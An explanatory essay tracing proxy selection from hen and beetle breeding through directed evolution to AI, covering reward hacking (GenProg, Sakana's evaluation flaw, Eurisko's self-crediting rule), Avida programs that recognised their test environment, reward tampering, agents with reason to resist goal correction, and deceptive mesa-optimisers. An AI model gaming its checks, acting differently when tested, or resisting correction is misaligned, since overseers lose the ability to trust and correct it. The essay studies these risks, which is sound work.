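A hen's aggressive genes might lead her to lay 10 extra eggs a year but reduce each cagemate's output by 2. If she is alone in a cage, the net effect is +10 eggs. In a cage of four it is 10 − 6 = +4, and in a cage of twelve it is 10 − 22 = −12. (Real social effects probably weaken in bigger groups, so the last figure may overstate the loss.) A breeder who tests hens alone will always prefer her. A breeder who tests unrelated hens together and keeps the best layers will also prefer her, because the damage shows up in her cagemates' records instead of her own. Ellen and colleagues show that selecting individuals in this way can make the whole population worse at the trait the breeder selects for.

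William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried selecting whole cages of hens. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that he housed each rooster's daughters together and kept or rejected them as a group. Between the second and sixth generations, the yearly death rate fell from 68% to 8.8% and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, while the rate of laying among live hens rose only from 52% to 68%, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation.

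These figures compare one year's hens with another's, so better care could have contributed. Muir did keep an unselected line for comparison, but housed those hens one to a cage. A later trial gives firmer evidence. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describe how they put three lines of hens, all with intact beaks, into both single cages and cages of twelve. One was the cage-selected line and another the unselected line. The third was a new sample of the commercial strain from which Muir had started, after the company had spent 20 more years selecting it on performance in single cages. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, give the results:

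| Line | Egg production in single cages | Deaths by 58 weeks in 12-hen cages |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial, selected in single cages | best | 89% |
| Selected by whole cage | second | 20% |
| Unselected | worst | 54% |

In the shared cages, the cage-selected hens also produced the most eggs per hen housed. The commercial breeders had used the best statistical methods of their time, and their hens did better in single cages. On farms the difference would have been smaller, because farmers trim hens' beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking. But farmers need those measures partly because of how breeders bred the birds.

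Breeders can sometimes get better results by changing which animals live together while still selecting for the same trait. In an experiment with Japanese quail, researchers kept two lines in cages of 16 and selected both for weight at 43 days, using the same statistical model. The line caged with random birds did not respond significantly to selection, while the line caged with half-siblings responded about ten times as strongly and had a lower death rate (6.6% compared with 8.5%). A bully caged with relatives mostly harms birds that share its genes, which lowers its family's weights and makes the breeder less likely to select it.

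In theory, an index that weighs each bird's direct and social effects should do even better. When researchers tried such an index on quail, it beat ordinary selection but fell short of the predicted gain. Muir and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to errors in the estimated genetic correlations, and add that selection itself changes those correlations. An initially accurate index can therefore become inaccurate as the animals change.

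Selecting directly against pecking also works. Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment that reduced pecking significantly in three generations, but someone had to watch the hens and count pecks, which takes too long for a company with many thousands of birds. Breeders now test birds under a wider range of conditions instead. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* lists separate laying records for single cages, group cages and practical conditions, and includes deaths and feathering among the traits. According to WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments*, companies place each rooster's offspring on different farms and in different housing because some families do well in one setting and badly in another.

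### Small beetle populations and how they got there

A breeder can measure exactly what she wants to change and still get an unexpected result, because she assumed the change would come about in a particular way. In 1976 the biologist Michael Wade selected populations of flour beetles by the number of adults they contained. He started each of 48 populations with 16 adults, counted the adults after 37 days, and used the smallest populations to found the next round. In a parallel series he used the largest. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. Populations that Wade did not select as groups shrank from over 200 beetles to about 50, apparently because traits that helped individual beetles made their populations smaller.

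Biologists once hoped that selection between groups would produce animals that restrained their own breeding for the common good. When Wade selected beetle populations for low numbers, they became small in different ways, depending on their genes. Some did lay fewer eggs, but others took longer to develop, and in some the beetles ate more of one another's young than unselected beetles did. The small populations differed significantly from each other in five of the nine traits he examined. On average, their adults ate fewer eggs and larvae than unselected adults, although popular retellings sometimes attribute the whole result to cannibalism.

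Selection on groups is powerful. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) lists a dozen lines of laboratory work, all of which showed a significant response, usually larger than classical theory would suggest. According to Indiana University, a recent review found 280 studies of selection at several levels, but the reviewers warn that researchers have probably left some negative results unpublished.

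One of Goodnight's own experiments shows why these responses can be fragile. He kept two species of flour beetle together and selected pairs for either the population size of one species or how readily one species moved away. The pairs responded to selection, but when he separated the species, all the differences between the selected lines vanished. When he then paired each selected species with an unselected population of the other, the differences in movement returned but those in population size did not. Selection had changed how the two particular populations affected each other, so neither would have kept the desired size in a different setting.

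### You get what you screen for

In directed evolution, protein engineers make thousands of mutated copies of a gene, let bacteria or yeast produce the proteins, test them, and mutate the genes for the best ones again. Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, is known for the warning "you get what you screen for". In 1993 she and Keqin Chen wanted an enzyme that would work in dimethylformamide, a solvent in which the natural version barely works, so they tested the mutants in it. The resulting enzyme was 256 times as active there as the natural one.

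The reaction an engineer wants often produces no visible change, so she tests with a substitute molecule that releases a coloured dye when the enzyme cuts it. Mutants can then get better at cutting the substitute while improving less, or not at all, on the real target. Another common problem is that a mutation that helps an enzyme survive high temperatures may also slow it at normal ones, which a test for survival alone won't reveal. In 1998 Lori Giver, Arnold and colleagues tested for both heat resistance and activity at lower temperatures. After six rounds, their enzyme withstood temperatures about 14°C higher and was no less active at lower ones. The second test was easy to add because they already knew which property they might lose.

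### Programs that pass the test

In software, selection can favor solutions that exploit the test itself. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and dozens of colleagues, collects researchers' accounts of such cases. The accounts are anecdotes, many from the 1990s and 2000s, so they show what can happen but not how often.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over land. Some evolved into tall, stiff towers that reached a high speed during the test by falling over. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by mutation and selection, was used to fix a list-sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so the repaired program always returned an empty list. Another set of tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg's solution deleted the file and produced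 no output, so the comparison showed no difference.

A student project from 1997 evolved programs to play noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program won by placing its mark very far away. Its opponents ran out of memory when representing the enormous board this required, so they crashed and lost.

The same thing happened in February 2025 to Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. Its "AI CUDA Engineer" used language models to write programs for graphics chips and evolutionary selection to keep the fastest. The company announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Users soon found that one program with a reported speed-up of 150 times was about three times slower than the standard version. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

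Better scoring can close such gaps. Later in 2025, the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system, on many mathematical problems. It was good at finding loopholes in their scoring, such as too much tolerance for approximate answers, so they made the scoring stricter and used exact arithmetic.

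### The chess tournament

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that selection would damage an AI's goals, not just spoil a few of its answers. He imagined someone copying an AI many times, mutating the copies blindly and keeping those that played the best chess. A mutation that wrecks an ability the AI doesn't need for chess won't hurt its play. If the mutation also frees some computing power, the copy plays better, so selection favors the damage. The mutations are blind and the score measures only chess, so neither would catch the problem.

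He argued that the AI's goals would also shrink to "Win at chess," whatever it valued at first. If the AI starts out wanting to benefit people and plays chess because its programmers asked it to, a copy that simply wants to win makes the same moves with less thought. He thought this would apply even to self-preservation, which people often assume any evolved mind must have. The AI would evolve an instinct to protect its pawns, because games threaten pawns, but none to protect its own memory, which no game threatens.

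He accepted that a tournament could preserve a trait if it selected for that trait directly and tested it in different contexts. If an AI plays because people asked it to, for example, some rounds would have to include people asking it to stop. He doubted that any self-contained test could be as varied as the world, so he thought blind selection would always eventually weaken sensitivity to context. But varied tests could delay this. If the AI began with detailed goals, almost any simple mutation to them would fail at least one test, and a complicated mutation that passed every test would take much longer to appear. He hoped that nobody would still be using blind mutation by then. He also suggested shielding the goal system from mutation altogether. He concluded that undirected evolution is unsafe, and that directed evolution might work but would be "substantially less safe than self-modification".

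The breeding results support the central step in his argument. The commercial hens' records kept improving in single cages while the birds became worse at living together, which the records didn't show. But the results don't support the idea that selection quickly removes everything it fails to test. Forty years of selection for milk delayed conception by a month, but cows could still conceive. Muir's cage-selected hens showed no change in egg weight and survived heat better than the other two lines, although nobody had selected them for heat tolerance.

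The formula for correlated response explains the difference. An untested trait falls quickly only if the genes that raise the score also lower that trait. If the trait and the score are genetically unrelated, the trait changes slowly through chance and new mutations. If they share helpful genes, it improves. Cows also had to calve before they gave any milk, so the milk records were a weak test of fertility. Yudkowsky's argument is about where blind selection ends up after a very long time, and he may still be right about that. For shorter runs, a developer would need to know how strongly the score conflicts with each disposition she wants to keep. Breeders can estimate this from pedigrees, but AI developers have no comparable records.

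The remedies that worked for breeders fit his conditions for a safe tournament. Muir used cages to select directly for the trait that mattered, and companies now test hens in many settings. But in each case, people already knew what had gone wrong and could measure it by counting dead hens or missed pregnancies. It is much harder to write a test for whether an AI plays chess for its owner's sake or its own.

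Yudkowsky also proposed screening each mutation for harm before letting it spread. Lehman and colleagues describe an earlier, similar attempt by the computer scientist Charles Ofria in Avida, a world of small self-copying programs. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he ran each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. After a while the copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop copying themselves there. When Ofria made the test's inputs look like those of the main world, the programs evolved to speed up at random, only some of the time, so some of them passed by luck.

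Ofria's screen only measured what each mutant did, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a screen intelligent enough to foresee what a change would do. The language models that wrote Sakana's programs did not make changes blindly, but flawed programs still got through because they were selected only by score. Hen breeders have an easier job because they can put a family of birds on a working farm and count how many survive in the conditions their relatives will face on other farms.

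## What happens when a system can rewrite its own goals or the code that scores it?

Unlike a hen, which can't edit her breeder's records, a program that can rewrite itself may be able to edit its own records, the code that calculates its score, or the goal that the score stands for. Eurisko, one of the first programs that could change its own rules, soon produced a rule that falsified its records. Theorists have since argued that a more capable system would leave its goals alone, because it would judge any new goal by its current ones. The argument holds for an idealised agent but is much weaker for agents that make mistakes or whose goal is only to receive a reward.

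### The rule that took credit

Douglas Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, described a program he conceived in 1976 and built at Stanford University. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often been useful, try a more general version of it". Eurisko applied these heuristics to set theory, chip design and a naval war game. It also applied them to one another, so it could write new heuristics and change old ones.

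Every concept and heuristic in Eurisko had a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which rose when it proved useful and fell when it didn't. In the war game, for example, energy guns started with a Worth of 500. After many simulated battles, Eurisko found that a ship with enough armour was immune to them. Fleets that carried energy guns kept losing, and the guns' Worth fell to 100. Eurisko preferred heuristics with a higher Worth, so the scores also affected what it did next.

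This worked well when a new rule simply failed. Eurisko once took a heuristic that needed several conditions to hold and made a version that needed only one of them to hold. The new version registered as possibly relevant much more often than the original, but turned out to be relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote some new rules against making that kind of change.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, called H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. After watching it closely, he found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

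This is an early case of wireheading in a machine. H59 changed the record of which rules had discovered what, and Eurisko's usual calculation of Worth then gave it a high score. This required no intent, because Eurisko produced many rules, and one that happened to record itself as the source of other rules' work was bound to score well.

Eurisko also found loopholes that were useful to Lenat. It designed the fleets with which he won a national tournament of the war game in 1981 and again in 1982. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. This loophole helped Lenat win the tournament, as he wanted, whereas H59's loophole produced a high score without the good heuristics he was after.

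Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small "meta-level" of code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

Another bug removed itself. During what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Because this heuristic was also machine-made, it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

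While Eurisko worked on the war game, Lenat also reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of running time, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win. Eurisko could also change the code that controlled its own operation, but this always led to bugs. It also replaced slow tests in its code with faster ones that were sometimes wrong, and most of these replacements were bugs too.

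Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goal system, as Lenat had done, would probably work for any AI early on but not in the long run. An AI that understands and rewrites its whole design will keep only the features it sees a reason for, so it would eventually remove a barrier that served none of its goals. He proposed that the AI instead treat any change that explicitly refers to its goal system as possibly dangerous. If it can't predict what the change would do, it should leave the goal system alone. As its predictions improve, it can safely allow itself more changes.

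This check might well have missed H59, which wrote only to a list of discoverers and did not change the scoring rule. Yudkowsky would answer that a moderately mature AI could recognise the result as bad. But that requires an AI whose goal is good heuristics, and Eurisko had only the scores.

### Why a capable agent would keep its goals

Suppose an AI wants to cure diseases and could rewrite itself to want to win at chess instead. It predicts that its future self would then play chess and cure nobody, so its current goal gives it a reason not to make the change. The future self would be content, but contentment isn't the AI's goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals for this reason.

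Yudkowsky had used similar reasoning in 2001 to answer a worry about subgoals. Designers might make an AI curious so that it learns things that help people, but the AI could come to find curiosity more interesting than helping, and put curiosity first. He called this the "rogue subgoal" theory and thought it treated a subgoal as a small agent with ambitions. In the goal system he had in mind, a subgoal is only a prediction that something will serve the supergoal. One decision process chooses every action, including every change to the AI itself, by how well it is likely to serve the supergoal, so subgoals, in his words, "do not have independent decisive power".

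He considered a subgoal that has a 90% chance of leading to the goal above it. If the AI overwrote the stored figure with 100%, it would spend more time on the subgoal. Suppose the goal above is worth 10, so the subgoal is worth 9, and another use of the same time is worth 9.5. After the overwrite, the AI would value the subgoal at 10 and choose it over the better option, losing 0.5 in value. The AI can calculate this loss beforehand, so it wouldn't overwrite the figure.

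Yudkowsky's reply is correct for the system he described, in which a single decision process compares every change with a supergoal, but a builder has to make sure that her system works that way. Eurisko had no such process. Its heuristics competed for Worth, and any of them could write to the shared records, so H59 could raise its own Worth.

He had earlier seen a possible weakness in that design. Fabulich (2000), in the mailing-list reply *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI*, quotes his concern that the best way to play chess is the same whether an AI is friendly or hostile. The AI would therefore learn a great deal about its subgoals, while the supergoal and its links to them would gain no detail and remain "crystalline and brittle". For example, an AI could have years of practice at chess but almost none at working out when its supergoal required it to stop playing.

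### Three agents and an easier goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made the argument for goal preservation precise. At each step, their agent does something in the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, discounting later ones:

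value = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + ...

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the scores at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The lower γ is, the less the agent cares about the future.

This leaves two things open. The agent could score the future by the utility function it has now or by the one it will have then. It could also expect to go on behaving as it does now, or expect its behaviour to change along with its goal. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by how they settle this:

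- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its present utility function, and assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how a rewrite would change its behaviour.

One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The designer wants it to find good moves. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

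Suppose γ is 0.9 and good play scores an average of 0.6 per step. Under the easy utility function, every move is equally good, so the agent would play carelessly and score only 0.1 per step by the original standard. The agent can either keep its utility function or make one more good move and rewrite it. A constant score of s per step has a total value of s / (1 − 0.9), or 10s, so keeping the old function is worth 6 for all three agents.

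If it rewrites, the hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at each step, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well and scores that play by its present function, so its expected total is again 6. The realistic agent expects 0.6 for the present move and 0.1 for each of the nine later ones, for a total of 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
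|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | keeps |

After the rewrite, the hedonistic agent no longer aims to win at chess. At worst, its only aim is to survive so that it can keep its perfect score, which may make it hard to shut down. The ignorant agent does not aim to rewrite itself, but it might do so by accident, just as a robot that doesn't know where its computer is might damage that computer. Everitt and colleagues prove that both agents can do arbitrarily badly by their original utility function.

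They also prove that a realistic agent that starts out making the best choices will keep making them, by its original standard, however it modifies itself. It can still rewrite its code to run faster, since this doesn't make its choices worse. Its designer therefore doesn't have to punish self-modification, and doing so could also prevent useful changes.

Bill Hibbard had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent changed itself only if the change was a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition and show that the agent is safe even if it breaks ties at random. They admit that their result is "nearly tautological", since the realistic agent is defined as maximising its original utility. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows designers that the agent must foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its present goal.

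### A goal that is only a number

The realistic agent keeps its utility function, but that function may refer to the wrong thing. Many AI systems learn from a reward signal, and the chess agent's original utility was the last reward it had received. Everitt and colleagues point out in a footnote that their theorem doesn't rule out such an agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

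Suppose tampering takes one move that earns nothing, after which the reward is 1 at every step. Tampering is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 6 for honest play. A realistic agent that wants reward will therefore tamper without changing its goal. If its utility instead depended on games it had really won, the same plan would be worth only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, because it would waste a move and gain nothing from the false reports.

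Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for this kind of interference with the evidence or reward that reaches an agent, and treat rewriting a utility function as a separate problem. By their definition, H59 was wireheading. Olds's rats were too, in a sense, because they pressed a pedal that produced the reward without the food.

Hibbard's remedy was to define utility by the agent's model of the world instead of by its observations. Such an agent has no reason to deceive itself, and he proved that it also has no reason to rewrite its utility function so that it would want to deceive itself. But the designer must then describe a won game or a healthy patient in terms of a model that the agent learns, which is much harder than sending the agent a numerical reward.

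*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises later work on "reward tampering". Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna used causal diagrams to work out when an agent gains by interfering with the process that rewards it. They found designs that remove this incentive, including one in which the agent judges its plans by its current reward function. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne analysed an advanced agent that intervenes in how it receives its reward.

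*The Veto Variable* concludes from this work that an agent will treat the people who set and enforce its goals as another part of the environment to shape. This follows for agents that would score better by interfering with those people, but not for every design, as the work on removing the incentive shows. The models also don't estimate how likely a real system is to discover such an opportunity.

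### Small errors over many rewrites

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent always makes the best possible choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it is slightly less than perfect. They considered an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by some small amount ε, measured in total discounted value. If it can't modify itself, its choices never fall short by more than ε. If it can, the loss it faces by step t can be as large as

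ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the most that any agent could lose, which is 1 / (1 − γ).

The reason is that the agent discounts the future. With γ at 0.9, a loss that begins at the next step counts for only 90% as much today. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 may therefore hand over to a successor that tolerates 0.0111, and that successor may hand over to one that tolerates 0.0123. Each version makes only a slightly worse choice than it should, but the standard falls by the same proportion every time. The most an agent can achieve here is 10, so this agent starts out within 0.1% of perfection:

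| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.08 |
| 41 | 0.68 |
| 51 | 1.94 |
| 61 | 5.56 |
| 67 | 10 |

By step 67, the agent may be doing as badly as possible. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. If γ is 0.99 and the agent again starts within 0.1% of perfection, the same decline takes 689 steps.

Errors of knowledge don't grow this way. Suppose instead that the agent always makes the choice it judges best, but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01. It can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, however often it rewrites itself. If its predictions of what it will see next are off by up to one percentage point, it can lose up to about 1.65. A small error of choice causes much less loss at first, and exceeds this amount only at step 50. But the limit on the loss from prediction errors doesn't rise with further rewrites, because an agent that chooses perfectly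 won't adopt a successor it judges to be worse, and its judgments stay nearly right.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their agent can make any change to itself at any time, and no person ever steps in to correct it. It also can't reason explicitly about its own fallibility, and an agent that could might be more reluctant to change itself. The result matters only to people who care about the distant future more than the agent does, because the total loss is never more than 0.01 when judged from the first step with the agent's own discounting. But designers often make an agent discount the future only because long-range planning takes too much computation, and those designers would care a lot about what it does at step 67.

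The result shows that the guarantee is fragile for realistic agents. The guarantee is exact only when ε is zero, meaning the agent chooses perfectly. No real system does, least of all today's language-model agents that edit their own instructions and code.

In 2008 Yudkowsky described a similar danger in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He expected an AI built without deep understanding to improve itself haphazardly at first, making changes that increased its capability but might also shift its values. Once it could improve itself reliably, it would protect whatever values it then had, and they would "freeze". The argument for goal preservation would apply to the AI only from that point, too late to prevent any earlier shift in its values.

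Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that an AI's goal would survive a billion successive changes. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, and nothing ever repaired it, the goal would have about a 37% chance of surviving a million changes and practically no chance of surviving a billion. For a 90% chance of surviving a billion, the risk from each change would have to be about one in ten billion. Ordinary testing could not show that a risk is so small, which is one reason he wanted proofs. Much larger risks would be acceptable if people or the AI itself could detect a corrupted goal and restore the old one.

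### Why an agent can't simply prove that its successor is safe

Suppose an agent plans to replace itself with a successor that will act only when it can prove that an action is safe. Before handing over control, the agent would like to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. This is a problem if both use the same axioms, because the agent is then trying to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

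A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why an agent cannot safely vouch in advance for its successor's proofs about every possible action. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a system that can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" can also prove the statement. An agent that could vouch in advance for all its successor's proofs could therefore immediately prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

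The agent can avoid this problem by giving its successor weaker axioms that the agent can prove sound. But the successor must then give even weaker axioms to its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes partial solutions. In one, the successor may only prove theorems and must leave all actions to the original agent. In practice, this means limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Lenat's protected meta-level was a crude version of this restriction, though he added it for a different reason. Logicians have also constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power.

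The problem also affects models of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics economists and computer scientists use to describe rational agents become inconsistent when the agents can reason about their own reasoning. It offers two replacements that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system that weighs arguments instead of requiring proofs might be able to trust itself, but nobody yet knows in detail how such a system would work.

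Despite the obstacle, an agent can still prove some things about its own code, such as that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, because that doesn't require trusting the routine's judgement. The difficulty arises when the agent tries to replace the part of itself that decides what to believe, where a mistake would matter most.

### Changes that make an agent harder to correct

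Even if a system's goals stay the same, rewriting itself can damage its ability to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that a self-modifying agent is guaranteed to remain able to learn from a limited number of examples only if its changes can never raise its capacity (roughly, the variety of patterns it can fit) above a fixed limit. Without such a limit, changes that each look useful can make a learnable task unlearnable.

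Suppose an operator marks 50 of an agent's answers as wrong. If the agent's capacity is small, it can fit these corrections only by changing its general rule, which also changes its answers to similar questions. If its capacity is very large, it can store them as 50 exceptions and otherwise behave as before. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses this problem and warns that an agent may become so resistant to new information that feedback is "toothless".

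Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard that lets an agent adopt a change only if the change improves its results on data set aside for checking and keeps its capacity below a fixed cap. Their theorem covers every possible source of data, including the least favourable. An agent above the cap won't necessarily stop learning, since large neural networks often learn general rules even though they could memorise their training examples. If results on the checking data are a poor proxy for what the designer wants, an agent can meet both conditions and still get better at something else.

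### When the first goal is wrong

All the arguments for goal preservation concern the goal the agent starts with. Everitt and colleagues themselves say that protecting a utility function from change is "of little consolation" if it was a bad one to begin with. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists, among the ways to wipe out humanity, an AI that improves itself with near-certain reliability and always keeps the same goal, built by people who didn't understand what that goal would lead to.

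A bad initial goal is harder to fix in a realistic agent. Suppose the software manager replaces her staff with such an agent and makes its goal the number of bugs fixed. It plants bugs and fixes 20 a day. When she notices, she tries to change its goal to the quality of the software. The agent predicts that it would then fix only two real bugs a day. Because it judges the change by its current goal, it sees a loss of 18 fixes a day and has a reason to stop her. A hedonistic agent might have let her make the change if the new goal was easy to satisfy.

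A designer could try to avoid this by giving the agent an incomplete goal and having it learn the rest from her. Everitt and colleagues warn that this can fail too. If learning works by changing the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will judge future changes by its current function. It may therefore rewrite itself to stop learning and permanently keep a goal that she meant only as a starting point.

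## When a system builds or trains a part, what goal does the part pursue?

Everitt and colleagues could give their agents any utility function because the agents were theoretical. Any goal a neural network has is a by-product of training, not something written into it. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the network scores well. The trainer may be a person, a company or, increasingly, another AI agent.

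The manager has the same difficulty with the newcomer she trained using only the bonus. He fixes plenty of bugs, but she can't tell why. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a trained program would have a goal of its own, and how that goal could differ from what its trainers rewarded.

### A search that finds a searcher

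Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans, outputs or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did all the searching.

A trained network may be like the bottle cap, with fixed habits that scored well in training. It may also run a search of its own, as a chess program does when it compares possible moves. In that case there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta"). The base objective is the score that training uses to choose between networks. The mesa-objective is the standard that the network uses to choose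 between its own plans. In symbols:

θ* = the weights θ for which O_base(π_θ) is highest

π_θ = the behaviour π for which O_mesa(π | θ) is highest

Training scores the weights θ only by the behaviour π_θ that they produce, so the mesa-objective, O_mesa, affects the score only through that behaviour. If two mesa-objectives lead to the same behaviour in training, they get the same score, even if the programmers intended only one of them.

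A system's goal can diverge from its designer's aim at two points. For example, a manager wants good software but rewards bug fixes, and the newcomer she rewards may come to care only about her approval. Researchers call the problem of matching the reward to the aim "outer alignment", and the problem of matching the learned goal to the reward "inner alignment". In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study a common failure of outer alignment, in which people's reward functions mix what they want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. The rest of this section is mostly about inner alignment, which can fail even if the reward is perfect.

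Not every task needs a searcher. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become useful when a system meets many different situations. They measure effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training has P bits to spend and there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs different behaviour. Effort spent on ready-made habits has to be divided among the N situations, while a search procedure helps in all of them. If a procedure that contributes x bits in each situation costs f(x) bits to build, the best x is the one that maximises

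(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 20 bits to build. With 10 kinds of situation, habits alone provide 100 bits in each, while search alone provides 50. With 100 kinds, habits provide 10 and search still provides 50. Search provides more than habits when there are more than 20 kinds of situation.

Training also tends to favour simple programs, and a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Large networks, memory and tasks that involve predicting people, who are optimisers themselves, should also make search more likely. A penalty on computing time should make it less likely. Training a network through small improvements should too, because half a search procedure may be useless.

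Hubinger and colleagues chose to give theoretical reasons rather than examples, and wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. It is still hard to tell whether a given network is a mesa-optimiser, because nobody has a precise general definition of an optimiser or a reliable way to interpret a network's internal workings.

### Three ways to score well with the wrong goal

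A mesa-optimiser is "pseudo-aligned" if its goal agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere else. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for doors or to look for red things. Its behaviour in a maze with blue doors and red furniture would show which goal it had learned, but it never meets such a maze in training. Hubinger and colleagues describe three kinds of pseudo-alignment and illustrate two of them with a cleaning robot.

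In **proxy alignment**, the robot pursues a goal that normally correlates with the base objective. One robot's goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This keeps the floors clean until the robot finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again, much as the manager's staff planted bugs. Another robot's goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor in training because that is the easiest place to get dust, but in a home with potted plants it vacuums up the soil.

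In **approximate alignment**, the network has nearly the right goal but can't represent it exactly. Suppose owners reward a robot for removing whatever they consider rubbish, and the closest goal a small network can represent is "remove loose objects smaller than a coin". The robot will do well on most floors, but it will throw away a dropped earring.

In **suboptimality alignment**, the robot has the wrong goal and a mistaken belief hides this. Its goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and it cleans because it believes the dirt it removes is destroyed. Once it learns that the dirt is just moved somewhere else, it has no reason to clean. Better knowledge makes its behaviour worse, as it did for Samuelson and Swinkels' agent, which kept an old liking after its estimates had improved.

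Training may not find the right goal even when the training data contain enough information to identify it. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. A network that pursues light and one that pursues button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but the two networks get the same score because they behave identically.

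Proxies can also save computation. A child who dislikes pain doesn't have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Hubinger and colleagues also expect networks to learn proxies first. Knowing what sweeping is for doesn't help a robot that can't yet sweep, so training is unlikely to produce that knowledge until later.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats "deceptive alignment" as the most worrying case. A capable system with the wrong goal might understand what its trainers reward, and behave accordingly only because this serves its own goal. It could then stop behaving well once doing so no longer serves that goal.

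### A gene that spreads at its carriers' expense

Natural selection can favour a part of an organism that harms the whole. Some house mice carry the t-haplotype, a block of genes on chromosome 17 that are usually inherited together. A male with one copy would normally pass it to half his offspring, but often passes it to 90% or more. The block impairs swimming in all his sperm, then partly restores it in the sperm that carry the block, so those sperm reach the egg first.

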